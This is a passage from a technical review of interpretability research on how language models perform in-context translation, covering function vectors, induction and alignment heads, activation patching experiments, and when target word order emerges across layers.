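Suppose accuracy is 40% without exchange, 60% with only the queries and keys changed, 45% with only the values changed, and 70% with both. Changing the queries and keys adds 20 points if the values are unchanged and 25 if they are changed, so the queries and keys contribute 22.5 points on average. By the same calculation, the values contribute 7.5. In the real results, the contribution of the queries and keys was also usually larger, and it was more consistently positive. Exchange therefore helps mainly by directing attention to informative demonstrations.

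Translation prompts are often ambiguous. "Der Lehrer trinkt das Wasser" fits the rule "use the English order", while "Der Lehrer hat das Wasser getrunken" shows that German sometimes puts the main verb last. If the same mechanism applies to sentences, a model translating "the woman has closed the window" should give more weight to the second demonstration.

These results may not fully apply to translation. On ordinary word tasks, Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads gave more weight to later demonstrations, although this preference weakened when there were ten. Zaranis and colleagues had earlier found that the first demonstration contributed most in sentence translation. The findings may differ because the first study looked at a few heads and the second at contributions to the whole final state, but they may also reflect a real difference between the tasks.

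### The counting hypothesis

*Counting Hypothesis* (Lee and Vijayan, February 2026) proposes that a model recognizes a task by adding up the contexts that the demonstrations share. In its example, the demonstrations are "Paris: France, London: UK" and the query is Washington DC. "Paris" could suggest France or fashion, and the paper proposes that the model represents these possibilities in different parts of the hidden state, one for geography and another for art. Both demonstrations activate the geography part, so the model outputs the geographical answer, the US.

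The hypothesis has three assumptions:

- The output of a feed-forward layer is a mixture of possible answers, which compete as they pass through the layers.
- All demonstrations receive about the same attention.
- Answers that belong to different contexts occupy different subspaces of the hidden state.

Lee and Vijayan looked for shared contexts by breaking hidden states into recurring components. They analyzed the answers in the demonstrations and the colons just before them separately, in six models and six tasks that included English–French word pairs. In most cases, the two sets had some very similar components. The hidden state at the last colon, where the model predicts its answer, also contained components found in the earlier answers.

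The hypothesis predicts this, but so do other explanations. Each colon comes just before an answer, so its state should resemble that answer whether or not the model counts anything. Lee and Vijayan didn't change the components to see whether the model's answers would change.

A test of whether the components were related to accuracy compared the strongest component with the next three. The ratio differed between right and wrong answers in 11 of 18 combinations of model and task, but for English–French the difference was not significant in any of the three models tested.

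Bakalova and colleagues' ambiguous prompts also pose a problem for simple counting. "Put, put" fits both the past tense and copying, so if seven of ten demonstrations use such verbs, all ten fit the past tense and only seven fit copying. Counting the demonstrations equally would favor the past tense, which is the right rule, but the model was right only about half the time when information couldn't pass between demonstrations. The shift in attention that Wang and colleagues found more directly contradicts the assumption of equal attention. Lee and Vijayan accept that attention may be unequal, and expect counting to become less accurate but still work.

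### How often steering fails

Most studies of function vectors test only a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested steering methods on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 word-level tasks included translation between English and four European languages. They compared the accuracy of each steered model with its accuracy when given five demonstrations, and counted the model–task pairs that reached a given share of it:

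| Method | At least 50% of five-demonstration accuracy | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The best settings came from a search over the layer, the strength of the vector and the number of heads. Even with these settings, nearly a quarter of the pairs didn't reach half the accuracy that demonstrations gave. The researchers found no clear pattern in the models' architecture that explained this.

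Function vectors worked especially poorly for translation out of English. Those for translation into English were most effective with relatively few heads, but those for translation out of English improved when the researchers used 64 or 128. Da Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that a small group of heads doesn't always encode the task.

Lasnier and colleagues nevertheless got good translations out of English with about 1% of each group of heads. One possible reason is that they separately selected language heads, which a method based on shuffled word pairs can miss. If a vector doesn't clearly specify the target language, this would do little harm in translation into English, the likely default, but more in translation into French. Lasnier and colleagues also added each head's output at its own layer and repeated this for every new token, while Da Silva and colleagues added a single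 sum at one layer. Running both methods on the same models would show which difference matters.

### Do these vectors contain grammatical roles?

Most function vectors are built from word pairs that have no subject or object. A vector built from "green, vert" and "red, rouge" can represent "translate into French", but those prompts contain no information about where to put an object. If the vector then helps the model translate a sentence correctly, the word order must come from what the model learned about French during training.

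The sentences in Lasnier and colleagues' prompts do have word order, but their corruptions were not designed to isolate it:

| Translations in the demonstrations | Target language | Meaning matches | Target word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | yes | yes | yes |
| correct, but in assorted languages | no | yes | not consistently |
| unrelated sentences in the target language | yes | no | yes |
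| correct words in a different order (not tested) | yes | yes | no |

The unrelated sentences still show where verbs go in the target language. A head that carried only word order would so have little to repair in those prompts, and would more likely show up as a language head.

Exchanging vectors between translation directions also suggests that the translation heads don't specify word order. Japanese and Hindi put the verb after the object, while French usually puts it before. If the heads specified an order, using their English–Japanese vector in a translation into French should damage the result, but such exchanges generally do little damage. The order probably depends on the language vector, the model's knowledge of the language, or both.

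A fixed vector may also be unable to perform some kinds of reordering. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared word translation with a task called Reverse, in which the output depends on the order of the input. Their own method, the task operator, starts from an exact description of what demonstrations do to a head:

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

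Here *u* is the head's output with demonstrations, *u*′ is its output when it can't attend to them, *w* is the share of attention that stays on the other tokens, and *b* is what the head copies from the demonstrations. If 70% of the attention goes to the demonstrations, then *w* is 0.3. The task operator uses averages of *w* and *b* at many positions, so its effect still depends on the current query through *u*′. These were the accuracies, in percent:

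| Model and task | Eight demonstrations | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 71.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Reverse | 48.4 | 6.3 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, translation | 68.8 | 36.7 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, Reverse | 67.2 | 21.1 | 60.2 |

The operator's effect also depends on which tokens it acts on. In Qwen3 4B, limiting it to the fixed tokens of the prompt template left translation accuracy at 67.2% but lowered accuracy on Reverse from 39.1% to 7.8%. For reversal, the demonstrations have to change how the model processes the query's tokens and the output. Translating into Turkish may not require this, because Turkish word order was in the model's training data and the model may need only a signal to use Turkish. Translating into a word order the model hasn't been trained on would be a harder test.

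A more direct test would use two sets of Turkish demonstrations that differ only in word order, such as "çocuk kapıyı açar" and "çocuk açar kapıyı". Subtracting the average head outputs for one set from those for the other would cancel most of what the sets share, including the language. A researcher could add the difference at "kadın" in a prompt without demonstrations and check whether "pencereyi" becomes more likely relative to "kapatır".

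A source sentence such as "it is the window that the woman closes" ends with the verb, so it would show whether the vector promotes the object or just the last English word. After "kadın", the vector should make "pencereyi" more likely if it promotes the object, or "kapatır" if it promotes the last word.

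## How the model finds the source word to translate next

After writing "kadın" ("the woman"), a model needs information about the English word "window" to continue with "pencereyi". Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so one or more attention heads have to bring that information to "kadın", either directly or through other tokens. A function vector can't supply it, because researchers add the same vector for every sentence.

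Several kinds of attention head might locate the source word to translate next. Researchers found most of them by studying models on repeated text, word lists or single-word translation, where the next source word is easy to find.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head makes B more likely:

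$$[A][B] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict them from its knowledge of language. An induction head attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

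The mechanism typically involves two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "red fox" and, later, "red" again. The first head copies information about each token to the next token, so the state at "fox" records that "red" came before it. At the second "red", the query of the second head, called the induction head, matches this record, so the head attends to "fox" and copies it.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads might produce most in-context learning. The heads form early in training, just when models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models that have only attention layers, removing the heads eliminated almost all of this ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th, not by accuracy on tasks with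 demonstrations.

Exact matching isn't enough for translation. If the only demonstration is "çocuk kapıyı açar" ("the child opens the door"), "kadın" ("woman") has no earlier occurrence to match. If the demonstration were "kadın kapıyı açar" ("the woman opens the door"), copying the word after the match would produce "kapıyı", the wrong object.

A looser rule could match words by meaning, so that "kadın" matches "woman" in the query sentence. But the next English word is the verb, which the head also has to skip to produce the usual Turkish order.

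### A head that follows a sentence in another language

Olsson and colleagues found an attention head that seems to identify the source word to translate next. It was in layer 7 of a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. The text gave the same sentence in English, then French, then German. As the model processed a translation, the head attended to the words in the earlier versions that matched the translation's next word in meaning.

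The attention moved through the source sentences roughly in step with the translation, except where the languages differed in word order or number of tokens. For example, "I've ever seen" is "ich je gesehen habe" in German, literally "I ever seen have". After "ich", a head that follows the meaning has to skip "'ve" and attend to "ever", then return to "'ve" after "gesehen".

The same head also passed the tests on random tokens, although its copying score was much lower than that of a head that copies text literally:

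| Head | Layer | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 7 of 40 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The translation head's direct effect was helpful overall, but it didn't always raise the logit of the correct translation, even when the head attended to the matching word. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers have to process the head's output first. Direct logit attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the logits, so it could underestimate such a head's contribution.

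The paper acknowledges that this example is anecdotal, and it doesn't test whether removing the head makes the translation worse. The example shows that a head can follow a change in word order, but not why the head attends to "ever" rather than "'ve".

### Copying tokens and copying words

A head that copies one token at a time would work poorly when a Turkish word and its English equivalent have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, the concept induction head, which copies whole words.

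They identified these heads by patching. One of their example words is "waxwing", a bird, whose tokens are "w", "ax" and "wing":

1. The clean prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again followed by "w". The model should continue with "ax".
2. The altered prompt has different tokens in its first half, so the model has nothing to copy.
3. At the last random token before the final "w", the researchers replace one head's output in the altered prompt with its output in the clean one.
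4. They measure how much the probability of "ax" rises at the next position.

$$\text{concept copying} = P(\text{ax} \mid \text{altered, patched}) - P(\text{ax} \mid \text{altered})$$

The score is the average over 1,024 names and phrases. At the patched position, the next token is "w" and the one after it is "ax", so a head that raises the probability of "ax" must carry more than the next token, and probably the whole word. The token copying score instead uses random tokens in place of a word and measures the effect on the next token.

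The two scores picked out largely different heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Concept heads were mostly in the early to middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. The two types of head also attended to different tokens. When Llama 2 7B was about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads attended to "ane", by which point the model has read the whole word.

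To test what the heads do, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by the beginning of a parallel list, such as the English translations. They replaced the output of the highest-scoring heads of one kind with its average over unrelated text. In Llama 2 7B, the results were:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translating words into English, finding synonyms or antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
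| Copying random tokens | little change | accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

The model can copy English words by either route, so losing one does little harm. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but removing the token heads gave less clear results in Pythia 6.9B. When every word was a single token, the difference between translation and verbatim copying was smaller, so token heads may help translate short words.

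Removing 32 token heads also made Llama 2 7B paraphrase a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. The paraphrase moved "a kind of opalescent light" from before the phrase about the "fiery orb" to after it. This is only one example, but it suggests that concept heads can supply the content of a sentence without determining the order of its phrases.

The translation task kept the words in the same order, so the next English word was always the translation of the next word in the other list. A head could therefore find the word to translate by matching the last word translated and moving forward one word. In the running example, this strategy would select "closes".

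### From a verb to its subject or object

A head could also use the grammatical link between two words. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, tested whether a head that attends to one word raises the score of a word that depends on it. They called these semantic induction heads and looked for them among the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B. They used English paragraphs, without demonstrations or translation.

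For the verb "closes" and its object "window", the measurement works as follows. The researchers find positions, at or after the later of the two words, where a head attends to "closes" more than 2.2 times as much as to any other token. They pass the head's output through the model's output matrix to get a probability $p_k$ for each word *k* in the text so far. They then subtract the average of these probabilities and set negative results to zero:

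$$q_k = \max(0,\; p_k - \bar p)$$

The relation index is the object's share of what remains:

$$a = \frac{q_{\text{window}}}{\sum_k q_k}$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.01 for "the", 0.04 for "woman", 0.01 for "closes" and 0.06 for "window". Their average is 0.03, so *q* is 0.01 for "woman", 0.03 for "window" and 0 for the other two. The relation index is 0.03 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.75. A head's final index is the average over many positions and word pairs.

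The highest indexes were close to 0.3 for both subjects and objects. They were below 0.1 when the researchers replaced the verb's subject or object with the tenth token of the text. About ten heads stood out for objects, and more did for subjects.

That baseline shows that the heads don't favor just any word, but it doesn't show that they use grammar. The tenth token may be an article or a preposition, and a head could favor "window" because of its meaning, since people often close windows. A stricter comparison would measure whether the index for "author" as an object falls when "the lawyer saved the author" becomes "the author saved the lawyer".

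Another problem is that English puts the object after the verb. In a left-to-right model, the state at "closes" therefore can't contain "window", and a head that copies only from "closes" would have to rely on general associations. As written, however, the formula applies the head's copying matrix to the state at the current token, which can already contain "window". In that case, the index doesn't measure what the head copies from the verb.

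Ren and colleagues linked these heads to in-context learning by training another model, which had 20 layers, and saving it every 200 steps. The model learned to give answers in the right format from about step 400, and to find the pattern in the demonstrations from about step 1,000 or 2,000. The relation index of some heads began to rise around the same time as the model began finding the pattern, but for others it rose from the start of training.

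The researchers inferred that the heads are crucial to in-context learning, but they didn't remove the heads to test this. Many abilities develop early in training, so two can appear together without one depending on the other. The demonstrations also came from small classification tasks, such as deciding whether a pair consisted of a verb and an object.

If such heads contribute to translation, the model may not need to attend to "window" from "kadın". A head could attend to "closes" and still promote a likely object. The attention map alone would then make it look as if the model were about to translate the verb.

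### Source, indicator and positional heads

Several groups have looked for the relevant heads in translation itself. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used prompts with a single word to translate. One prompt had the label "English", the word "cloud", and then the label "Chinese" written in Chinese. They made an altered prompt by replacing the Chinese label with "Nothing", then used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes the signal along one route through the model while holding other components at their original values.

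In Llama 2 7B, fewer than 5% of the attention heads changed the correct word's logit by more than 1%. Most of these heads were in layers 12 to 20 or the last two layers. Language pairs that had a source or target language in common shared more than 60% of these heads, and the two directions of one pair shared more than 70%.

Replacing the outputs of these heads with averages from altered prompts greatly reduced the accuracy of English-to-Chinese translation. When the researchers did the same to randomly chosen heads, accuracy changed by no more than 2%. They sorted the important heads by where they attended from the end of the prompt:

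| Type | Where it attends | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Source head | the word to translate | finding the source word |
| Indicator head | language names and punctuation such as colons | recognizing the task and where the translation starts |
| Positional head | mainly nearby tokens | keeping track of the context |

The inputs to the feed-forward layers showed roughly when the source word arrives. At first, they had almost no similarity to the source word's vector in the output matrix. The similarity rose between layers 15 and 25, when the source heads became active, and then declined as the target word became more prominent.

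The attention patterns suggest the functions in the last column of the table, but the experiment does not establish them. The prompt contains only one source word, so a source head might attend to it because it is the only noun, the only word in quotation marks or the only word without a translation.

The choice of altered prompt also limits which heads the method can find. "Cloud" appears in both prompts, so replacing the output of a head that copies it the same way for every target language changes nothing. The method therefore favors heads whose behavior depends on the label. The abstract of the published version, *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, describes a more precise form of patching that acts on part of an activation. It reports the same three kinds of feature, still at the level of single words.

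### Token alignment heads

A researcher can check whether an attention head attends to the right source word each time the model writes a word of the translation. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found heads that map source tokens to target tokens in every model they studied. These heads were a small fraction of the total and were largely the same across language pairs. Removing them made translation much worse, while removing randomly chosen other heads had little effect. Performance on other multilingual tasks fell less, by varying amounts.

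Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, used the same kind of score to build a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The system has to stop before it translates words it hasn't heard yet, so it needs to know which source word each translated word depends on. A language model first labeled which source and target words correspond. The researchers then measured how often the attention of each head in Gemma 4 E4B peaked at the corresponding source token, and kept the best eight of 336 heads for each language pair:

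| English to | Best 8 heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |
| Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |

These are percentages of aligned tokens in sentences that the researchers hadn't used to select the heads. The prompts contained an instruction to translate but no demonstrations. Fuxa and Macháček let the attention peak move backward in the source because changes in word order require it.

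A head can score high while giving most of its attention to something other than the source word. On 78 test prompts, the selected heads gave an average of only 17% of their attention to the source sentence and about 81% to other parts of the prompt, including the translation so far. The source word that receives the most attention shows the alignment, even when that amount is small.

To study how a model selects a source word, a researcher should compute the score from the attention one position before the translated word. At "kadın", the model is still predicting the next word, "pencereyi". At "pencereyi", that prediction has already been made, and a head could find "window" just by matching the meanings of the two words. Fuxa and Macháček's system reads attention at the positions of the words it has drafted, so its high scores may partly reflect this easier match.

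The word alignments are another source of error. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used a similar score and found that its automatic aligner sometimes linked words to a source passage they didn't translate. These errors seem to have little effect on the ranking of heads, since 48 of the top 50 were the same when the paper repeated the analysis for Chinese with a different model as the aligner.

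It is less clear whether these heads are specific to translation. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) used a different method to identify translation heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Aya-23 8B across 56 translation directions. Removing the ten most helpful heads also weakened the models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in all eight languages tested. But removing random heads from the same layers had a similar-sized effect, so this is only weak evidence that the models use the same heads for both tasks.

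Lasnier and colleagues' method probably helps explain why their language and translation heads did not include Liu and colleagues' alignment heads. Lasnier and colleagues patched in each head's average output. An alignment head copies "window" in one prompt and "door" in another, so its average output contains no particular word, and patching it in can have little effect even if the head is essential for finding the source word.

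### Choosing among several matches

When different words have followed the same word earlier in a text, a basic induction head cannot distinguish between them. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan et al., 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco. After another "San", a head could attend to either "Antonio" or "Francisco". When the context pointed to San Antonio, an induction head in a late layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B attended more to "Antonio", while one in an early layer attended about equally to both.

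One experiment tested this choice with random tokens in recurring groups. If the groups are "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", then "c" comes before "a" in the second group but before "b" in the third, so the model has to identify the group to predict the next token. Removing all induction heads reduced accuracy to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

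An induction head that finds possible continuations seems to rely on a separate head for the context it needs to choose among them. When the researchers removed a head in the previous layer that copied information from each token to the next, the induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right group.

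Translation might work in a similar way, with one set of heads finding "closes" and "window" as possible next words and another supplying the information that favors "window". But these experiments didn't involve translation. The right continuation had also already appeared in the same group, whereas in a few-shot prompt "window" has never followed "kadın".

### Tracing why a head attends to a word

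Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduce a method, ACC++, for finding what makes a head attend to one token instead of another. Before the softmax, the score that a head at position *i* gives to position *j* is

$$s_{ij} = h_i^\top\, \Omega\, h_j$$

The matrix Ω combines the head's query and key weights. Each state is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the attention score is a sum too. ACC++ divides this score into contributions from each component along different directions, then removes the most influential ones until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that made the head attend where it did. Repeating this for the heads that produced the signals traces the circuit back toward the input.

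As an invented example, suppose a head at "kadın" gives these scores to the three main words of the query sentence, and an earlier component that marks objects contributes 3 of the 4 points for "window":

| Word | Score | Attention | Score without the signal | Attention without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 1 | 4% | 1 | 21% |
| closes | 2 | 11% | 2 | 58% |
| window | 4 | 84% | 1 | 21% |

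Without the signal, the head would attend mainly to "closes". That would mean the signal identified by the trace caused the choice, which an attention map can't show.

Franco and colleagues' most detailed case is in GPT-2 Small. The prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and the model should continue with "Kelly". Four attention heads add a signal to the state at "Kelly". An automatic procedure described this signal as marking the second item in a parallel pair. Another head adds a matching signal at the final "to". Because the two signals match, a head in layer 9 attends from that "to" back to "Kelly" and copies the name.

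In another prompt, Justin and Daniel are at a house and Daniel gives away a snack, so the answer is the first name, "Justin". The same layer-9 head copies this name, but can't use a signal for the second item to find it. The trace instead shows more general signals for parallel or repeated structure. Even if one head reliably attended to the right source word in translation, it might do so for different reasons in different sentences.

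The researchers also traced how another model, mGPT, does the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The languages shared many components, but the signals passing between those components were partly language-specific.

Each of these prompts was in a single language. A researcher tracing the Turkish prompt would have to explain how a query from a Turkish word matches a key from an English one. They would start at the head that attends from "kadın" to "window" and check whether the matching signals represent an object, a position or something else. They would need to check the descriptions of these signals by hand, because only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that fitted better than chance.

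### Role, position or what remains

There are at least three ways a head could select "window" after "kadın":

- **By role.** The state at "kadın" indicates that an object comes next, and the state at "window" marks it as an object. Other heads, which determine word order, would have to supply the first part.
- **By position.** The head attends to the second noun or the last word of the source sentence, as it did in the demonstrations.
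- **By what remains untranslated.** The head attends to source words that have no translation yet. "Closes" and "window" both qualify, so the head also needs some preference for nouns.

The high alignment scores in natural sentences are evidence against a rule as simple as "attend to the last word", because the sentences vary too much in length and structure for that rule to work. But the model could still be taking the untranslated words from left to right, since large parts of a translation often follow the source order. Separate scores for words whose relative order changes in translation would be more informative.

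Sentences with two objects can separate role from position. English allows both "the woman gives the child the book" and "the woman gives the book to the child". Suppose the demonstrations all have the form "the man sends the teacher the letter", with the Turkish "adam öğretmene mektubu gönderir", where the recipient comes right after the subject. The explanations then predict different choices:

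| Source sentence | Turkish so far | By role | By position (second noun) | By what remains (nouns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the woman gives the child the book | kadın | child | child | child or book |
| the woman gives the book to the child | kadın | child | book | child or book |
| the woman closes the window | adam ("the man") | window | window | woman or window |

In the second row, a head that follows roles would still attend to "child", while one that follows positions would switch to "book". A head that tracks only which nouns are still untranslated would favor neither.

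The third row uses demonstrations with a single object and a deliberately wrong translation. The wrong word, "adam" ("man"), fills the subject position in Turkish, so the role and position explanations both predict that the head attends to "window" next. But "woman" is still untranslated. If the head attends to "woman" more after "adam" than after the correct "kadın", it is sensitive to what remains untranslated. The wrong word could also confuse the model in other ways, so a researcher should compare its effect with that of a correct but less common translation of "woman".

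Passive sentences test whether a noun's role has to be stored at the noun itself. To translate "the woman is seen by the child" into the active Turkish sentence "çocuk kadını görür", the model has to return to "woman" after writing "çocuk". The state at "woman" can't reflect the verb, which comes later, so a head that selects "woman" by role would need information from another token, such as "seen". This would fit McCoy and colleagues' finding that changing a word's role usually required edits at several tokens.

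Patching can then test what causes the head to attend to "window". Many models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A researcher could give the key at "window" the rotation for a different position without changing the rest of the key. If attention stays on "window", the head isn't relying on that position signal, although the hidden state may contain other information about position. To test the effect of role, the researcher could replace the unrotated key with one from a sentence where "window" is the subject, such as "the window hits the woman".

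The model may combine several mechanisms to find the next source word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models do this when they retrieve linked words, and that the balance between mechanisms changes with the length of the list. Position might be enough in a short clause, while a longer sentence might require grammatical roles or a record of what the model has already translated.

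## How the model settles the target language's word order

A head that selects "window" by its role needs a signal at "kadın" that an object comes next. The English sentence alone can't supply this signal, because the order depends on the target language. Researchers have used activation patching to find the layer at which the signal reaches the position where the model chooses the next word, and to test whether it arrives there before the choice of language.

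### Language before meaning in single words

The method comes from an experiment on single words, which have no word order. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B two prompts with five translated words each. One ended with the German word for "book", to be translated into Italian. The other ended with the French word for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the Italian prompt into the Chinese prompt, one layer at a time. These were the likeliest next words over 200 such pairs:

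| Layer of the patch | Next word | Language | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 | Chinese | lemon |
| 12 to 16 | limone | Italian | lemon |
| 17 to 31 | libro | Italian | book |

The copied state contains only what had reached that position in the Italian prompt by that layer, and later layers get everything else from the Chinese prompt. The output "limone" therefore means that by layer 12 the state specified Italian but not yet the word to translate. Before layer 12, the state seems to have contained nothing specific to the task, since the researchers could patch in states from prompts with the same layout but random words in random languages without doing harm.

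The layers match what Lasnier and colleagues later found in the same model. Three of the language heads they matched with an earlier list are in layers 12, 14 and 16.

In a second experiment, Dumas and colleagues left the last token alone and replaced the state at the French word for "lemon" with a state for "book", from a chosen layer onward. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "book" if the replacement began by layer 15. In later layers, information about the original word had already reached the last token. Averaging the state for "book" over five language pairs worked even better than using one pair, but averaging over different prompts in one pair gave no similar improvement. They concluded that the model represents the concept independently of the language.

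The separation was less clear in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where "limone" had a smaller peak. The sequence also depends on the task. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that when models recall facts, the relation reaches the last token before the language does.

### Eight possible next words

*Separating Syntax from Language* adds word order as a third property. It tests three models: mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters and a balanced mix of training languages; Llama 3 8B, which learned mostly from English; and Aya Expanse 8B, whose language mix is not public. The three datasets each contrast two orders:

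| Dataset | Items | One order | The other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases | 197 | adjective first: Chinese, Dutch, English, German, Russian | noun first: French, Italian, Vietnamese |
| Subject–verb–object clauses | 154 | verb after subject: Chinese, English, Russian | object after subject: Japanese, Turkish |
| Modal verbs | 31 | modal before infinitive: Chinese, English, German | modal after infinitive: Turkish |

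The main example uses noun phrases. The base prompt contains "I saw the green car" and the start of its French translation, "J'ai vu la", so the next word should be "voiture" ("car"). The donor prompt contains "I saw the red chair" and the start of its Dutch translation, "Ik zag de", so the next word should be "rode" ("red"). Each prompt also includes one demonstration from the same dataset.

The two prompts differ in order, language and content. After a patch from the donor into the base prompt, the next word can match either prompt in each respect, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities:

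| Next word | Meaning | Order matches | Language matches | Content matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voiture | car | base | base | base |
| verte | green | donor | base | base |
| chaise | chair | base | base | donor |
| rouge | red | donor | base | donor |
| auto | car | base | donor | base |
| groene | green | donor | donor | base |
| stoel | chair | base | donor | donor |
| rode | red | donor | donor | donor |

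In Llama 3, patching an early layer left "voiture" as the most likely word. The most likely word became "verte" from layer 14, "groene" from layer 17 and "rode" from layer 19. Patching layer 14 therefore made the model put an adjective where French normally has the noun, but the adjective was still French and still described the car.

The same pair of languages gave a less clear result in Aya Expanse. Order and language switched together at layer 15, and "verte" became more likely but did not overtake "voiture". In mGPT, patching from German into Vietnamese switched the order first, then the language, then the content.

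### Verbs and objects

For clauses, suppose the base prompt sets up a Turkish translation of "the woman closes the window" and stops after "kadın" ("woman"), while the donor prompt sets up a Russian translation of another clause. Russian usually puts the verb right after the subject, so if the patch changes only the word order, the model should write "kapatır" ("closes") next instead of "pencereyi" ("the window"). With a Turkish donor and a Russian base, it should write "окно" ("window") right after "женщина" ("woman").

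The paper reports how much each kind of outcome gained in probability compared with a run without a patch. For the clauses, these are the largest gains, averaged over language combinations, with the layer where each occurred:

| Model | Order only | Order and language | Order, language and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 0.00 (layer 7) | 0.04 (layer 12) | 0.09 (layer 19) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.07 (layer 15) | 0.27 (layer 16) | 0.41 (layer 29) |
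| Llama 3 8B | 0.08 (layer 14) | 0.11 (layer 14) | 0.31 (layer 27) |

A gain of 0.08 would raise the probability of "kapatır" from, say, 2% to 10%. On average, a patch that changes only the order makes the other order more likely but usually leaves it far from certain. The French–Dutch example, where "verte" became the most likely word, is one of the clearer cases.

In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three datasets, the gain for word order peaks first, followed by language and then content. The exception is Llama 3 on the clauses, where the gains for word order and language both peak at layer 14. This tie occurs only when the donor's word order puts the verb next. When it puts the object next, as in Turkish, the three peaks are at layers 14, 16 and 26.

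The count of eight is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes mGPT's results for clauses and modal verbs, where the gain for order alone rounds to 0.00. The location of such a small peak means very little. The gain for modal verbs also depended on which verb the donor's order put next. When it was the infinitive, the gain for order alone was 0.12 in Aya Expanse and 0.10 in Llama 3, but when it was the modal, the gain was 0.00 in both.

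The averages also leave out the opposite outcome, in which the language changes but the order does not. For the Turkish base prompt, that would be "окно", a Russian word in the Turkish position. Among the possible outcomes, the probability that the donor's order wins is the sum of "order only" and "both", and the probability that its language wins is the sum of "language only" and "both". Subtracting one from the other gives

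$$P(\text{order}) - P(\text{language}) = P(\text{order only}) - P(\text{language only})$$

If "kapatır" has a probability of 10% and "окно" 3%, order is ahead by 7 percentage points. If "окно" has 15% instead, language is ahead by 5 points, even though "kapatır" still has 10%. In the French–Dutch example, the language-only word "auto" never took the lead, but comparing the two averages for clauses would be stronger evidence that order comes first.

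A small test on natural text was inconclusive. It used noun phrases from 27 sentences in FLORES-200, a collection of professionally translated sentences. Order alone gained 0.09 in Aya Expanse and 0.04 in Llama 3, but lost 0.04 in mGPT. In Llama 3, order and language again peaked at the same layer.

### English words in the target order

Wendler and colleagues found English words in the middle layers of Llama 2 during translation between other languages. *Separating Syntax from Language* uses the logit lens to check the order in which such words appear. When Llama 3 translates "Ich sah den roten Apfel" ("I saw the red apple") from German into French, the middle layers favor "apple" over "red" after "J'ai vu la", where French needs the noun. When the model translates from French into German, they favor "red".

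The first direction is more informative because German and English both put the adjective first, so neither language's order can explain why "apple" is ahead. This is evidence against the idea that the model composes an English phrase in English order and then rearranges it. Aya Expanse behaved like Llama 3, while mGPT's middle layers showed no English words.

The researchers also used the lens on an English-to-German translation while patching in layer 14 from a French prompt. The English noun then spiked in the middle layers, and later the German noun began to compete with the German adjective. The patch had changed the order of the English words, and the German output partly followed the new order.

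The model may already have settled on French when the lens shows an English word, because the state could specify French in a direction that the lens can't detect. The lens results therefore show that the target order becomes visible before target-language words do, but not that the model settles the order before the language.

### Heads that change the order

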